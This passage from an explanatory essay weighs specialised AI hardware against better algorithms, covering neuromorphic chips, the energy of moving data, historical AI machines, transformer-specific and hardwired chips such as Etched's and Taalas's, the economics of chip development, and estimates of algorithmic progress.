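The comparison is unfair to the special machines in one respect, because they used much older manufacturing processes. SpiNNaker was made with a 130-nanometre process, while the gaming GPU was made with a 5-nanometre one. Senk and colleagues expect that a specialised design made with a newer process could run 100 times faster than real time, but think ordinary chips would struggle to reach ten times.

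The simulated network didn't learn, which is a more serious limitation for the question of learning. Its connections stayed fixed, and some of the programs saved memory by regenerating them when needed or by giving a whole group of neurons the same weight. Senk and colleagues expect simulations with learning to take longer. The test also doesn't show whether a spiking network can do anything useful.

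Some tests show much larger gaps. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) compares SpiNNaker2, the successor to SpiNNaker, with a consumer CPU and GPU on networks of 4 to 512 neurons. SpiNNaker2 took 5 to 12 microseconds per step and was 100 to 1,000 times faster than the others. But these networks are far too small to keep a GPU busy. The GPU must have taken at least half a millisecond per step, while the simulator that Senk and colleagues describe needs only about 10 microseconds to start its kernels. Most of the GPU's delay was therefore probably due to software that nobody had tuned for such a small job.

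The biggest difference in speed comes from BrainScaleS, an analogue machine that gives each neuron its own circuit. It runs 10,000 times faster than a real brain, which would make it about 2,700 times faster than the gaming GPU. However, only a smaller version of the cortex network fits on it, so the two machines haven't run the same network.

Mike Davies of Intel argues that spiking networks need dedicated chips to deliver their savings in power and time. He also admits that training methods and software are still a problem (Ward-Foxton, 2023, *What Is Holding Back Neuromorphic Computing?*). Figures from Katti and colleagues suggest that lower energy use per operation isn't the main source of the saving. Intel's Loihi 2 does about 15 trillion operations per second per watt, less than three times as many as an H100. To save much more than that, a spiking network has to skip most operations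 by keeping its neurons silent.

### The energy of moving a number

Chips also use more energy to move a number than to multiply it. According to Patel and Singh, fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an arithmetic operation takes a few. These are widely used estimates for an older 45-nanometre process, and both numbers are lower on newer chips. But Patel and Singh say the energy needed to move data has fallen more slowly than the energy needed for arithmetic.

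At the lower figure, fetching a 16-bit weight takes about 325 picojoules, a quarter of the energy for 64 bits. Suppose that multiplying the weight by an input and adding the result takes another 5 picojoules. If the chip uses the weight once, the total is 330 picojoules, 98% of it for fetching. If the chip uses the weight for a batch of 100 examples, the total falls to about 8 picojoules per example. An algorithm that can't use batches therefore takes more time and, in this example, about 40 times as much energy.

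This is the best physical argument for storing weights where the chip uses them. In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) list such storage first among the advantages of neuromorphic systems, along with sparse signals and learning rules that don't have to send errors back through many layers. They add that engineers could achieve the same savings without imitating the brain, though they expect using the brain as a guide to be quicker.

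Communication takes energy in the brain too. Katti and colleagues cite an estimate that the grey matter of the human cortex uses about 1.67 watts to send signals and only 0.05 watts to compute with them. But each signal takes very little energy. Senk and colleagues give a range of 19 to 760 femtojoules per signal at a synapse (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). The gaming GPU used between 100,000 and 4 million times as much. The specialised chips were hardly more efficient, so choosing a GPU over the other machines people can make today doesn't explain most of this gap.

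### When money can cover the loss

If an algorithm runs 200 times slower than it would on a suitable chip, a rich enough laboratory can make up for this by buying 200 times as many chips, as long as the work can be divided among them. How much the slowdown matters therefore depends on the size of the experiment and the budget. The table compares three cases from earlier calculations: training the image network ResNet-152 on one Rubin, running a trial of 10²⁴ FLOP on 100 Rubins, and the number of such trials that OpenAI could have run in a year with the chips it used for research. The figures without a penalty assume that the Rubins run at peak speed.

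| Penalty | ResNet-152 on one Rubin | 10²⁴ FLOP on 100 Rubins | Trials a year at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 minutes | 29 days | 9,000 |
| 4 times | 3 hours | 4 months | 2,250 |
| 200 times | 6 days | 16 years | 45 |
| 10,000 times | 9.5 months | 800 years | 1 |

With a 200-fold slowdown, a student can test an idea on a network the size of ResNet-152 within a week, and a large company can try it at the scale of a human lifetime. A university with 100 GPUs can do only the smaller test. With a 10,000-fold slowdown, even that test takes most of a year on one GPU, and a researcher who has to fix a mistake and start again may well give up.

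Extra money doesn't speed up a long chain of steps, and it soon runs out if the penalty grows with the size of the problem. If simulating some physical device takes twice as long for each part added to it, the simulation takes about 1,000 times as long for ten added parts and a trillion times as long for 40. Doubling a laboratory's budget would let it add only one more part. The measured penalties for sparse or spiking networks are mostly fixed factors, and none grows like this. Better software has already reduced several of them.

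### How large a loss each view needs

The view that the algorithm must come first holds only if the penalty for running on unsuitable hardware is moderate. If every algorithm ran almost equally well on every chip, designers could safely choose the chip first. The 16-fold difference between the H100's matrix units and its other arithmetic units makes that risky. But researchers must also be able to test an algorithm before it has its own chip. Based on the figures for ResNet-152, such tests remain practical up to a slowdown of several hundred times, and perhaps a few thousand for someone with many GPUs. The view would fail for an algorithm that showed no benefit in small trials and ran 10,000 times too slowly in large ones.

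People who think existing computers are fast enough can tolerate a larger penalty, and how much larger depends on which computers they mean. Byrnes thought that the brain's algorithm might need about a hundredth of the computation his gaming PC could do. The factor of 208 for learning one example at a time would exceed that margin. It would hardly matter to OpenAI, because if Carlsmith's best guess is right, the company has enough chips to run a single brain-like system even with a penalty of up to a factor of a million, as long as it could divide the work among them.

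To show that learning can't be separated from the machine, someone would have to find a penalty that grows with size, a chain of steps that no ordinary chip can get through fast enough, or a fixed factor of at least about 10,000. The energy savings projected for mortal computation are in that range, but among measured results, the 2,700-fold speed of BrainScaleS comes closest. Kudithipudi and colleagues hope for a neuromorphic breakthrough like AlexNet, and they note that AlexNet needed only two GPUs, so a small neuromorphic system might be enough. Their hope is reasonable, but researchers could probably simulate a system that small on ordinary computers. In *GPU-RANC*, Hassan and Inouye (2024) simulated a 512-core neuromorphic design on GPUs, up to 780 times faster than the earlier serial version of their simulator.

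The hardware lottery can occur with the smallest penalty, because an idea only has to look worse than its rivals to be passed over. For the method that couldn't use an A100's matrix units, a 15-fold penalty was enough to hide a fourfold saving in operations. A company that knew about such a saving might be able to afford a chip designed for the method, but the researchers' results would give the company little reason to investigate it.

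## What became of machines built for one approach to AI

Companies and governments have repeatedly paid for machines designed around one approach to AI, usually before anyone knew how long the approach would last. The results help test the argument for finding the algorithm first. If that argument is right, these machines should mostly have failed because their designers chose the wrong algorithm. But a machine can also fail because ordinary chips catch up with it or because too few people write software for it. Waiting for the algorithm would not prevent either problem.

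### Machines for symbolic AI

In the early 1980s most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI and wrote their programs in Lisp. A Lisp program spends much of its time following lists of symbols and checking whether each item is a number, a word or another list. Ordinary processors did this slowly. Symbolics, a company that grew out of MIT's AI laboratory, sold Lisp machines, workstations with processors designed to make these checks while doing the rest of the work. The designers assumed that AI would continue to consist of rules that people write down.

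The makers of Lisp machines were right about their customers for a few years. But by the late 1980s, general-purpose workstations ran LISP about as fast for much less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Faster ordinary chips were the immediate cause, but symbolic AI was also losing support, so Lisp machines would probably have lost their customers a few years later even if they had kept their lead.

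The Japanese government made a larger bet of the same kind in 1982, when it started the ten-year Fifth Generation project. This is the clearest case of machines built for the wrong algorithm. The project's researchers expected intelligent computers to rely on logic programming, in which people supply facts and rules and the computer searches for conclusions. Given "every bird has wings" and "a sparrow is a bird", it can work out that a sparrow has wings. The project produced parallel computers that could do many such steps at once. But faster deduction didn't supply the enormous number of facts and rules that a task like translation needs, and the machines had no good way to learn them.

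The Connection Machine, which the American company Thinking Machines introduced in the mid-1980s, had up to 65,536 very simple processors. Its designer, Danny Hillis, wanted it to search large networks of linked facts. Hooker groups it with the Fifth Generation computers as a design that favoured LISP and Prolog and suited neural networks poorly. The company wasn't tied to symbolic AI, though. It added circuits for ordinary arithmetic and sold machines for scientific simulation, and its last model used standard workstation processors. The company went bankrupt after losing its early funding from DARPA, the American military research agency.

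Hillis was right that AI would need thousands of processors working at once. But in the 1980s, long before GPUs became common, there was no mass market for such a machine, and competing microprocessors were improving quickly. Hooker says they became about 1,000 times faster between 1980 and 2010, which means their speed doubled about every three years.

### Neural-network chips of the 1990s

The engineers who designed neural-network chips around 1990 chose the approach that eventually won, so a wrong algorithm can't explain why the best of their chips lost out. LeCun says ANNA, the Bell Laboratories chip, lost out because programmable signal-processing chips caught up with it. Hooker, who mentions the same chip, blames the cost of improvements, since each one required another custom chip and, without a consumer market, there were too few buyers to pay for it.

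These explanations fit together. A chip maker can survive losing its lead every few years if it can afford to keep producing better versions. Makers of graphics chips could afford to because millions of people bought their chips for games.

### TrueNorth

IBM's TrueNorth, the spiking chip that LeCun criticised in 2014, is a better test because its designers chose the hardware first. They wrote its specification and made a prototype in 2011, a year before AlexNet revived interest in convolutional networks. They assumed that some useful algorithm could run on spiking neurons with simple connections, but did not say which one.

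*Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* (Esser, Merolla and colleagues, 2016) describes the chip. It has 4,096 cores, each with 256 input lines, 256 neurons and a grid of connections between them. In total, it has about a million neurons and 256 million connections, which it can run in real time on about 70 milliwatts. At each step, a neuron adds up the weighted spikes that have reached it. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets to zero.

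To save energy, each core stores its own weights, and each neuron can send spikes to only one input line on one core. From there, the spikes can reach any of that core's 256 neurons. A convolutional network doesn't naturally fit this layout, because many units in one layer feed units throughout the next layer. The chip also has no equivalent of the smoothly varying units and precise weights that backpropagation normally uses.

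### Fitting backpropagation to the chip

Esser's group at IBM changed the network and its training until both fitted the chip. They had to solve three problems.

TrueNorth's neurons are either on or off, like the units of early neural networks, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output. Let r be a neuron's total input, adjusted so that the neuron fires when r is at least 0. During training, the group replaced the true slope of the output with:

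1 − |r|, or 0 if that is negative

A neuron with r = −0.2 stays off, but backpropagation assigns its output a slope of 0.8 and uses that slope to compute which weight changes would bring the neuron closer to firing. A neuron with r = −3 gets a slope of 0 because no small change would make it fire.

The second problem was that the network's weights could only be −1, 0 or 1, while gradient descent works by making small changes. The training program therefore kept a precise hidden value for each weight, adjusted that, and rounded it whenever it ran the network. A weight of 0 became 1 when its hidden value reached 0.6, and went back to 0 only when the hidden value fell to 0.4. This gap kept the weight from flipping back and forth at every update. If the hidden value starts at 0.55 and each update adds 0.04, the network still uses 0 after the first update, when the value is 0.59, and uses 1 after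 the second, when it is 0.63.

Finally, the group divided each layer into pieces small enough for one core. Each three-valued weight needs two input lines, one for +1 and one for −1, so a filter can have at most 128 inputs instead of 256. When a neuron's output had to reach several cores, the group used extra neurons to copy it.

All of this training took place on GPUs. The group then loaded the finished weights into TrueNorth, which did no learning itself.

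### How well it worked

Esser and colleagues tested the method on eight collections of pictures and sounds. They compared it with the best published systems that, like theirs, had trained without artificially altered copies of the data, except for the logos, where they used an unpublished network of their own:

| Task | Best other system | One TrueNorth chip | Best TrueNorth network |
|---|---|---|---|
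| Photographs, 10 classes | 91.7% | 83.4% | 89.3% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 65.4% | 55.6% | 65.5% |
| House numbers | 98.1% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Traffic signs | 99.5% | 96.5% | 97.2% |
| Company logos | 93.7% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| Detecting speech in noise | 95.0% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| Speech sounds with marked boundaries | 83.3% | 79.2% | 82.0% |
| Speech sounds without marked boundaries | 72.1% | 71.2% | 73.5% |

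A single chip processed between 1,200 and 2,600 examples per second while using 25 to 275 milliwatts. On the photographs with ten classes, it used about 0.16 millijoules per picture.

The accuracy and energy use are both impressive, but the best figures for each mostly come from different systems. Seven of the eight best networks were too large for one chip, and the group ran them in simulation because it couldn't yet connect several chips. On the ten-class photographs, the real chip made twice as many errors as the best other system. The most accurate network needed almost eight times as many cores, so it would probably use several times as much energy per picture. The power figures also leave out the power needed to run the sensor, convert pictures into spikes and move data to the chip.

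William Dally of NVIDIA told IEEE Spectrum that TrueNorth's energy advantage disappears once you account for accuracy. The table shows why he might think so, but it can't confirm his claim, because Esser and colleagues didn't measure the energy a GPU needs for the same tasks.

They see their results as support for TrueNorth's design, since the chip ran networks it wasn't designed for. This is a fair objection to the view that hardware designers must wait, because a chip can arrive before its algorithm and still be useful if researchers can adapt the algorithm. But the algorithm came from people using ordinary computers, and TrueNorth contributed nothing to its discovery. IBM's engineers could have made backpropagation much easier to fit if they had known in 2011 that it would be the algorithm to run.

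Software was a problem too. IBM said that more than 130 people at over 40 universities and research centres were using TrueNorth by late 2016. But Brian Van Essen, whose group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got neural networks running on it, said that choosing a suitable network and moving it to the chip was still a challenge. Anybody with a GPU, by contrast, could use standard tools and copy what thousands of others had done.

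### What came after TrueNorth

IBM's next chip, NorthPole, which it presented in 2023, has no spiking neurons. It runs ordinary neural networks with low-precision numbers and, like TrueNorth, keeps its memory next to its arithmetic units. IBM reported that NorthPole needed about a twenty-fifth of the energy that a GPU made with a similar manufacturing process needed to classify a picture. IBM thus kept the memory layout, which saves energy with almost any neural network, and dropped the spiking neurons, which critics had said lacked an algorithm.

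Intel stayed with spiking designs in its Loihi chips, the first of which appeared in 2017. These chips can change their own weights, so they are closer than TrueNorth to a machine for learning. Finding a good use for them has been harder than combining them into large systems, and Intel has supplied them mainly to researchers.

SpiNNaker's designers assumed the least about the algorithm, because they implemented its neurons entirely in software. But in the cortex simulations that Senk and colleagues reviewed, a single gaming GPU overtook SpiNNaker within four years, much as general-purpose chips had overtaken ANNA. SpiNNaker's successor, SpiNNaker2, has its clearest advantage on very small networks.

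In 2017, neuromorphic researchers hoped that deep learning would bring their chips to a mass market. Steve Furber, the head of SpiNNaker, predicted with 80% confidence that neuromorphic components would be ready for mobile phones in about five years. Phone makers did put neural networks on their devices within that time, but mostly ran them on small digital matrix multipliers. IEEE Spectrum had warned that established chip companies could make efficient chips for deep learning without learning a new way to design them, because deep learning needs only simple, low-precision arithmetic.

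### The TPU

Google started its first TPU project in 2013, when neural networks trained by backpropagation were already useful in its own products. According to Google's 2017 paper on the chip, it took 15 months to design, build and install. On average it ran Google's networks 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs the company compared it with. Later TPUs have appeared in MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which competitors can inspect one another's submissions.

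The TPU is the best evidence that knowing the algorithm first makes a special chip safer. Google already had the software and would use the chip itself. But nobody had published the transformer when the first TPU went into use in 2015, and the networks in Google's comparison included convolutional and recurrent ones but no transformers. The TPU remained useful after transformers appeared because its designers had specialised it for matrix multiplication rather than for any of those networks. The first version could only run networks that were already trained, and Google added training in the second.

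Designers who specialise further can save more but take a bigger risk. Two start-ups, Etched and Taalas, have recently tried to find out how far specialisation can go.

### Etched

In a 2024 statement titled *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI*, Etched announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers. The company admitted that if another network design replaced transformers, "our chips will be useless". It claimed a server with eight Sohu chips could do the work of 160 H100 GPUs.

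Etched's argument begins with how little of a GPU does the main calculation. An H100 has 528 matrix units, each with 512 circuits that multiply two numbers and add the result to a total. At about 10,000 transistors per circuit, they need:

528 × 512 × 10,000 = 2.7 billion transistors

This is only about 3% of the GPU's 80 billion transistors. Etched said most of the GPU's area goes to making it programmable, so a chip that runs only transformers can have many more arithmetic circuits. It also expected to keep over 90% of those circuits busy, compared with about 30% on a GPU. The 3% figure makes the possible gain look larger than it is, because some of the remaining transistors store and move data, which a transformer chip must also do.

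Etched also used the hardware lottery as a reason to invest. It argued that once transformers had their own chips, a rival design would have to run faster on GPUs than transformers ran on Sohu. This kind of advantage, which Hooker describes as a danger to research, made the bet safer for Etched.

Two years later, transformers were still dominant, but Etched had changed how it described its product. When it announced a working chip in June, Etched (2026) listed Mamba, which isn't a transformer, among the models its systems were running. In July, Etched (2026) said its hardware supports models of any shape, so customers don't have to bet on one design. The company doesn't explain the change. It may have found that buyers want protection against a new network design even while transformers are dominant.

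Investors valued Etched at $10.3 billion in July, and the company reports more than $1 billion in customer contracts. The speed of its hardware is harder to judge. Wafer's *breaking down Etched's Sohu*, an analysis from before the launch, noted that no independent benchmarks existed. Neither of Etched's 2026 announcements gives a speed, and in June the company was still validating its first racks with customers.

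### Taalas

Taalas went much further by making a chip for one trained model. Its HC1, launched in February 2026, has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's language model with 8 billion weights, built permanently into its circuit. Fetching weights from memory limits a GPU when it writes a single text, and the HC1 doesn't have to do this. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports the chief executive's claim that one transistor can store a four-bit weight and do the multiplication. A small amount of ordinary memory holds the text so far and adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour.

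Taalas says its HC1 chip generates 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for one user. By the company's figures, reported in SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), that is 73 times as many as NVIDIA's H200 GPU, at a tenth of the power. CNX Software tried the public demonstration for *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) and typically saw 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second. But that figure comes from the demonstration itself, and AI Central wrote three weeks after the launch that nobody had published an independent test.

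Comparing speeds for one user also favours Taalas, because a GPU can serve many users in one batch. By the earlier estimate, a Rubin GPU running a model of this size could write at most 1,200 words per second for a single text, but its arithmetic units could handle about 250,000 words per second in large batches. If HC1's total output is 17,000 words per second, HC1 is 14 times faster than the Rubin for one user and 15 times slower than the Rubin's theoretical limit for many. However, the Rubin uses much more power, and real programs seldom get near that limit.

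HC1's model is also worse than the original because Taalas stored its weights with only three or six bits each to fit them on the chip. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor who worked on the project, says this clearly lowered the model's quality. The model was already about 19 months old when the chip appeared, as Meta had released it in July 2024 (Willison 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*).

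Taalas's answer is to replace the chips quickly. Only two of more than 100 layers differ between chips for different models, and the company says it can prepare a new design for manufacturing in about two months. It therefore only has to assume that some customers will use the same model long enough to repay the cost of a new chip, not that a model will last for many years. That could be a good assumption for customers who have tested a model carefully and want its behaviour to stay the same, but it is a poor one for those who always want the newest model.

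AMD, an NVIDIA competitor, agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas and plans to use Taalas's chips alongside GPUs. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that the companies expected to complete the deal in the fourth quarter if regulators approved it. Taalas's next chip is for models with about 20 billion weights, which is still small by current standards.

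Neither start-up's hardware depends much on which learning algorithm trained the model. If somebody replaced backpropagation with a better way to train transformers, both could use the resulting models. A system that keeps changing its weights as it works would be a problem for Taalas, whose chip can learn only through its adapters. Etched could probably run such a system if its memory and software allowed the updates, but it designed its hardware for running models rather than training them.

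### An outside measurement

A chip from Groq, another designer of special chips, has had a more independent test. NVIDIA obtained Groq's technology in December 2025 in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Groq's chip can run different models, but it keeps their weights in fast memory beside the arithmetic units. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured a rack of these chips running Google's Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, at 3,431 tokens per second. The next-fastest public service reached 870.

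The fourfold lead is less certain than it sounds because Artificial Analysis tested a private system that handled one request at a time, while the other services shared their chips among many customers. NVIDIA had also announced a speed of 10,996 tokens per second in its own demonstration, more than three times the outside figure, although the conditions may have differed.

Fast memory takes up a lot of space, so each Groq chip holds only about 500 megabytes. Storing the weights alone of a 31-billion-weight model, at one byte each, takes 62 Groq chips, while a single Rubin can hold them all. NVIDIA presents the Groq chip as a partner for its GPUs, with the Groq chip generating the text, and AMD plans to use Taalas the same way. A company with both kinds of chip can use the specialized one where it helps without depending on it for everything.

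### What a new chip costs

Published figures for the cost of developing a chip vary widely, partly because they count different things. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* reports that Taalas spent about $30 million on HC1 with a team of 24, although it had raised over $200 million. Etched raised $800 million before it announced a working chip, but that money also paid for a factory in Taiwan and preparations for mass production.

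| Project | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Typical new chip, from Hooker's figures | 2–3 years | $30–80 million |
| Custom chip, Etched's 2024 estimate | "years" | $50–100 million |
| Taalas HC1 | about 2.5 years from founding to launch | about $30 million spent |
| Etched's first chip | under 3 years from first funding to working chip | $800 million raised |
| Another model on a Taalas chip | about 2 months, according to Taalas | not published |

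A large company can recover the cost of a custom chip with a small improvement in efficiency. Etched points out that if running a model costs $10 billion, a 1% saving is worth $100 million, enough to pay for the chip. A laboratory with an unproven algorithm has no such bill to reduce, so it needs a much larger advantage or a customer willing to fund a risky project.

### When a special chip is worth starting

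An illustrative calculation shows how large the advantage has to be. Suppose that a special chip would be s times as fast as today's best general chip at the same price. It takes L years to develop, and general chips double in speed every d years. When the special chip arrives, its remaining advantage is:

s ÷ 2^(L/d)

If a specialized chip takes three years to develop and general chips double in speed every two, the general chips become 2^1.5 = 2.8 times faster in the meantime. A tenfold advantage shrinks to 3.5 and a fourfold one to 1.4. If there is also an even chance that another algorithm will have replaced the one the chip was made for, leaving the chip worthless, the expected advantages halve to 1.8 and 0.7. A company would then do better, on average, to buy general chips than the fourfold one. The break-even point is an initial advantage of about 5.7.

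The advantage keeps shrinking after the chip goes on sale. Three years later, even the tenfold chip would be only 1.25 times as fast as a new general-purpose chip, assuming that people still used its algorithm.

The result also depends on how quickly general chips improve. At the rate Hooker gives for 1980 to 2010, a specialized chip's tenfold advantage would still be fivefold after three years. Etched said in 2024 that GPUs were becoming 2.5 times faster every two years, which would reduce the same advantage to about 2.5-fold over the same three years. But Etched also complained that GPUs had mostly become bigger rather than better, so a buyer who compares chips by price or energy would see slower progress.

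Such calculations can also overstate how long a chip's lead will last if they compare it with a weak competitor. ANNA was 500 times faster than a workstation, and general chips that double in speed every two years need about 18 years to make up that much. Yet signal-processing chips caught up in two to four years, because they were already much better than workstations at multiplying and adding. Similarly, Taalas's advantage falls from 73-fold to about 8.5-fold if HC1 is compared with Cerebras's large chip instead of NVIDIA's H200. An investor should compare a specialized chip with its strongest competitor, even if nobody has yet programmed that competitor for the task.

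### Designing chips faster

A shorter development time helps in two ways, because general chips have less time to improve and the algorithm has less time to become obsolete. The next table extends the illustration by assuming that the algorithm's chance of still being in use halves every three years:

| Development time | Expected advantage, initially tenfold | Expected advantage, initially fourfold |
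|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 years | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 year | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 months | 9.1 | 3.6 |

AI tools could save engineers time in describing circuits, arranging them on the chip and searching for errors. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* argues that AI agents that operate chip-design software are sharply reducing the cost of starting a new design. If a three-year project consists of two years of design and checking and one year of manufacturing and testing, making the design and checking four times faster would shorten the project to a year and a half. The expected advantage of the fourfold chip would then rise from 0.7 to 1.7, so the company should now develop it.

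Designing a chip faster doesn't shorten the year needed to manufacture and test it. Taalas saves manufacturing time by leaving almost all of its chip unchanged, but this works only when a new model fits the existing circuits. A new learning algorithm with a different pattern of calculation might need an entirely new chip.

The same AI tools would also help designers of general chips, and AI that speeds up research would help people replace algorithms sooner. Suppose general chips then doubled in speed every year and an algorithm's chance of survival halved every year. Even if the tenfold chip took only a year and a half to develop, its expected advantage would be 1.25, less than the 1.8 it had when chips and algorithms changed more slowly.

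## How much past progress came from algorithms and how much from speed

A laboratory choosing between better chips and better algorithms would want to know which has contributed more to past progress. People who credit speed point out that researchers already had backpropagation in the 1980s, but neural networks didn't become dominant until GPUs arrived. People who credit algorithms can show how much better an old network performs when trained with modern methods.

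### GPUs and the revival of neural networks

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, listed four recent deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. These had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and the researchers wanted to train one with 100 million. Training a network of that size took several weeks on a CPU and about a day on a desktop graphics card. Depending on the size of the network, the card was 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core CPU.

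Part of this speed came from better programs. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on the card took about 20 milliseconds, but arithmetic took only 0.5% of that time and moving the data took the rest. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the weights in the card's own memory throughout training. For another learning method, they wrote an algorithm whose steps could run in parallel, making it 5 to 15 times faster than earlier methods.

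A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested whether ordinary backpropagation had been good enough all along. Many researchers doubted that it could train a plain network with many layers, because the gradients shrink as they pass back from layer to layer. Cireşan's group suspected that such networks just needed more training. On a GPU, which ran backpropagation 40 times faster than a CPU, they trained networks of increasing size on the MNIST digits:

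| Weights | Training time | Errors on 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 23 hours | 49 |
| 3.3 million | 44 hours | 46 |
| 6.7 million | 67 hours | 41 |
| 12.1 million | 115 hours | 35 |

The largest network would have needed about six months on a CPU. The plain network made 35 errors, while the best earlier systems, which used more complicated methods, made 39 and 40. The four-error lead could be luck, since chance alone can easily change a count of 35 by about six. But the plain network had at least matched them, and Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), several such networks working together again beat all previously published methods.

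The 2010 result also depended on data. Before each pass, the researchers slightly rotated, stretched and warped the 60,000 training pictures, so the network rarely saw the same picture twice. They thought this was why such a large network could still read digits it hadn't seen. But the MNIST collection dated from 1998 and the warping method from 2003, so the main new element was the GPU.

AlexNet is a less clear case. In 2012 it used two GPUs, but it also used 1.3 million labelled photographs and a new training method called dropout, which randomly switches off some units so that the network can't rely too much on any of them. A faster computer couldn't have replaced the photographs, but slow computers had kept people from using all the data they had. According to *Building high level features*, researchers typically cut down their datasets and networks to finish training in a practical amount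 of time, which made the networks learn less.

### The bitter lesson

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton drew a general rule from cases like these in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more and more computation had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of the problem. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Building in knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off while computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton expected search and learning to keep benefiting from more computation.

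The digit networks fit this lesson only partly. A plain network did as well as more specialised systems, but the warped pictures reflected the human knowledge that a slightly tilted 3 is still a 3. Cireşan and colleagues tilted 1s and 7s only half as far as other digits because the two look alike. AlexNet's convolutions also built in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture.

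Somebody still has to find general methods that improve quickly enough to be worth running, so Sutton's lesson doesn't mean that speed matters more than ideas. Levin search, for example, can use any amount of computation and is still far too slow to be useful. For a laboratory choosing hardware, the lesson is a reason to avoid chips that build in one view of a problem, but not to put chips before algorithms.

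### Modern methods on a network from 1989

The best case for algorithms is an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI. In 2022 he rebuilt the network that LeCun's group had used to read handwritten zip codes in 1989. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 small pictures. Training had taken three days on a workstation and took about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, nearly 3,000 times faster. The original pictures are probably lost, so he made similar ones by shrinking MNIST digits. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

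He then improved the training methods without adding any new pictures:

| Change, added to those before it | Test digits misread |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| An error measure meant for choosing among ten classes | 87 |
| AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight | 72 |
| Shifting the training pictures by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Dropout, and units that turn negative sums into zero | 32 |

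With the first change, the network learned all its training pictures perfectly but did slightly worse on new ones, because it was memorising the training pictures. Most of the later improvement came from making memorisation harder. Together, the changes cut errors by about 60%. The improved network reads a digit as quickly as the old one, but it needs 80 passes through the training pictures instead of 23. Training it on the 1989 workstation would have taken almost 12 days.

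After that, Karpathy's other ideas helped little, and a transformer of about the same size did worse than the convolutional network. More data did help. With 50,000 training pictures, the old methods misread 54 digits and the modern ones 24. Karpathy thought further large gains would probably need a bigger network, so even someone in 1989 who knew all the modern methods would eventually need a bigger computer.

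Speed also helped him to make the changes. If each of the four had taken ten attempts to get right, the laptop could have done all 40 of the original training runs in an hour, while the workstation would have needed four months. Dropout and AdamW themselves date from the 2010s, when researchers had far faster machines than LeCun had in 1989. (The fastest hardware wasn't always best, though. On an A100 GPU, training was slower than on the laptop, probably because the network was tiny and learned from one picture at a time.)

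### How to measure better algorithms

A lower error rate is hard to compare with a faster computer, so researchers usually express improvements in algorithms as savings in computation. A compute-efficiency gain of 10 means that the same result now takes a tenth of the computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. Chips that double in speed every two years would have become about 11 times faster in the same period.

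They also cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. The computation used for training grew about ten million times over roughly the same period. The two factors multiply, so the models improved as if computation had grown 220 billion times. If each doubling counts equally, algorithms supplied 38% of the progress and computation 62%.

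Faster chips account for only part of that 62%. Chips that double in speed every two years become 32 times faster in ten years, which is far less than ten million. The rest came from chips better suited to neural networks and from companies buying more chips and running them for longer.

The estimates also miss most of the benefit of adapting an algorithm to a chip. They don't count FlashAttention, for example, because it saves time but not operations.

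More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 tests to place 179 AI models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(computation) + b

Here k measures how much more computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared smaller and larger versions of Meta's Llama models, since Meta had trained the versions within each generation in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from computation alone, a company would have needed this many times as much:

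e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = about 6

This result is very sensitive to k, which comes from only 12 models. With a lower k, computation helps less, so better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. Llama 2 gives a gain of about 4 a year and Llama 3.1 about 20, within a full range of 1 to 50.

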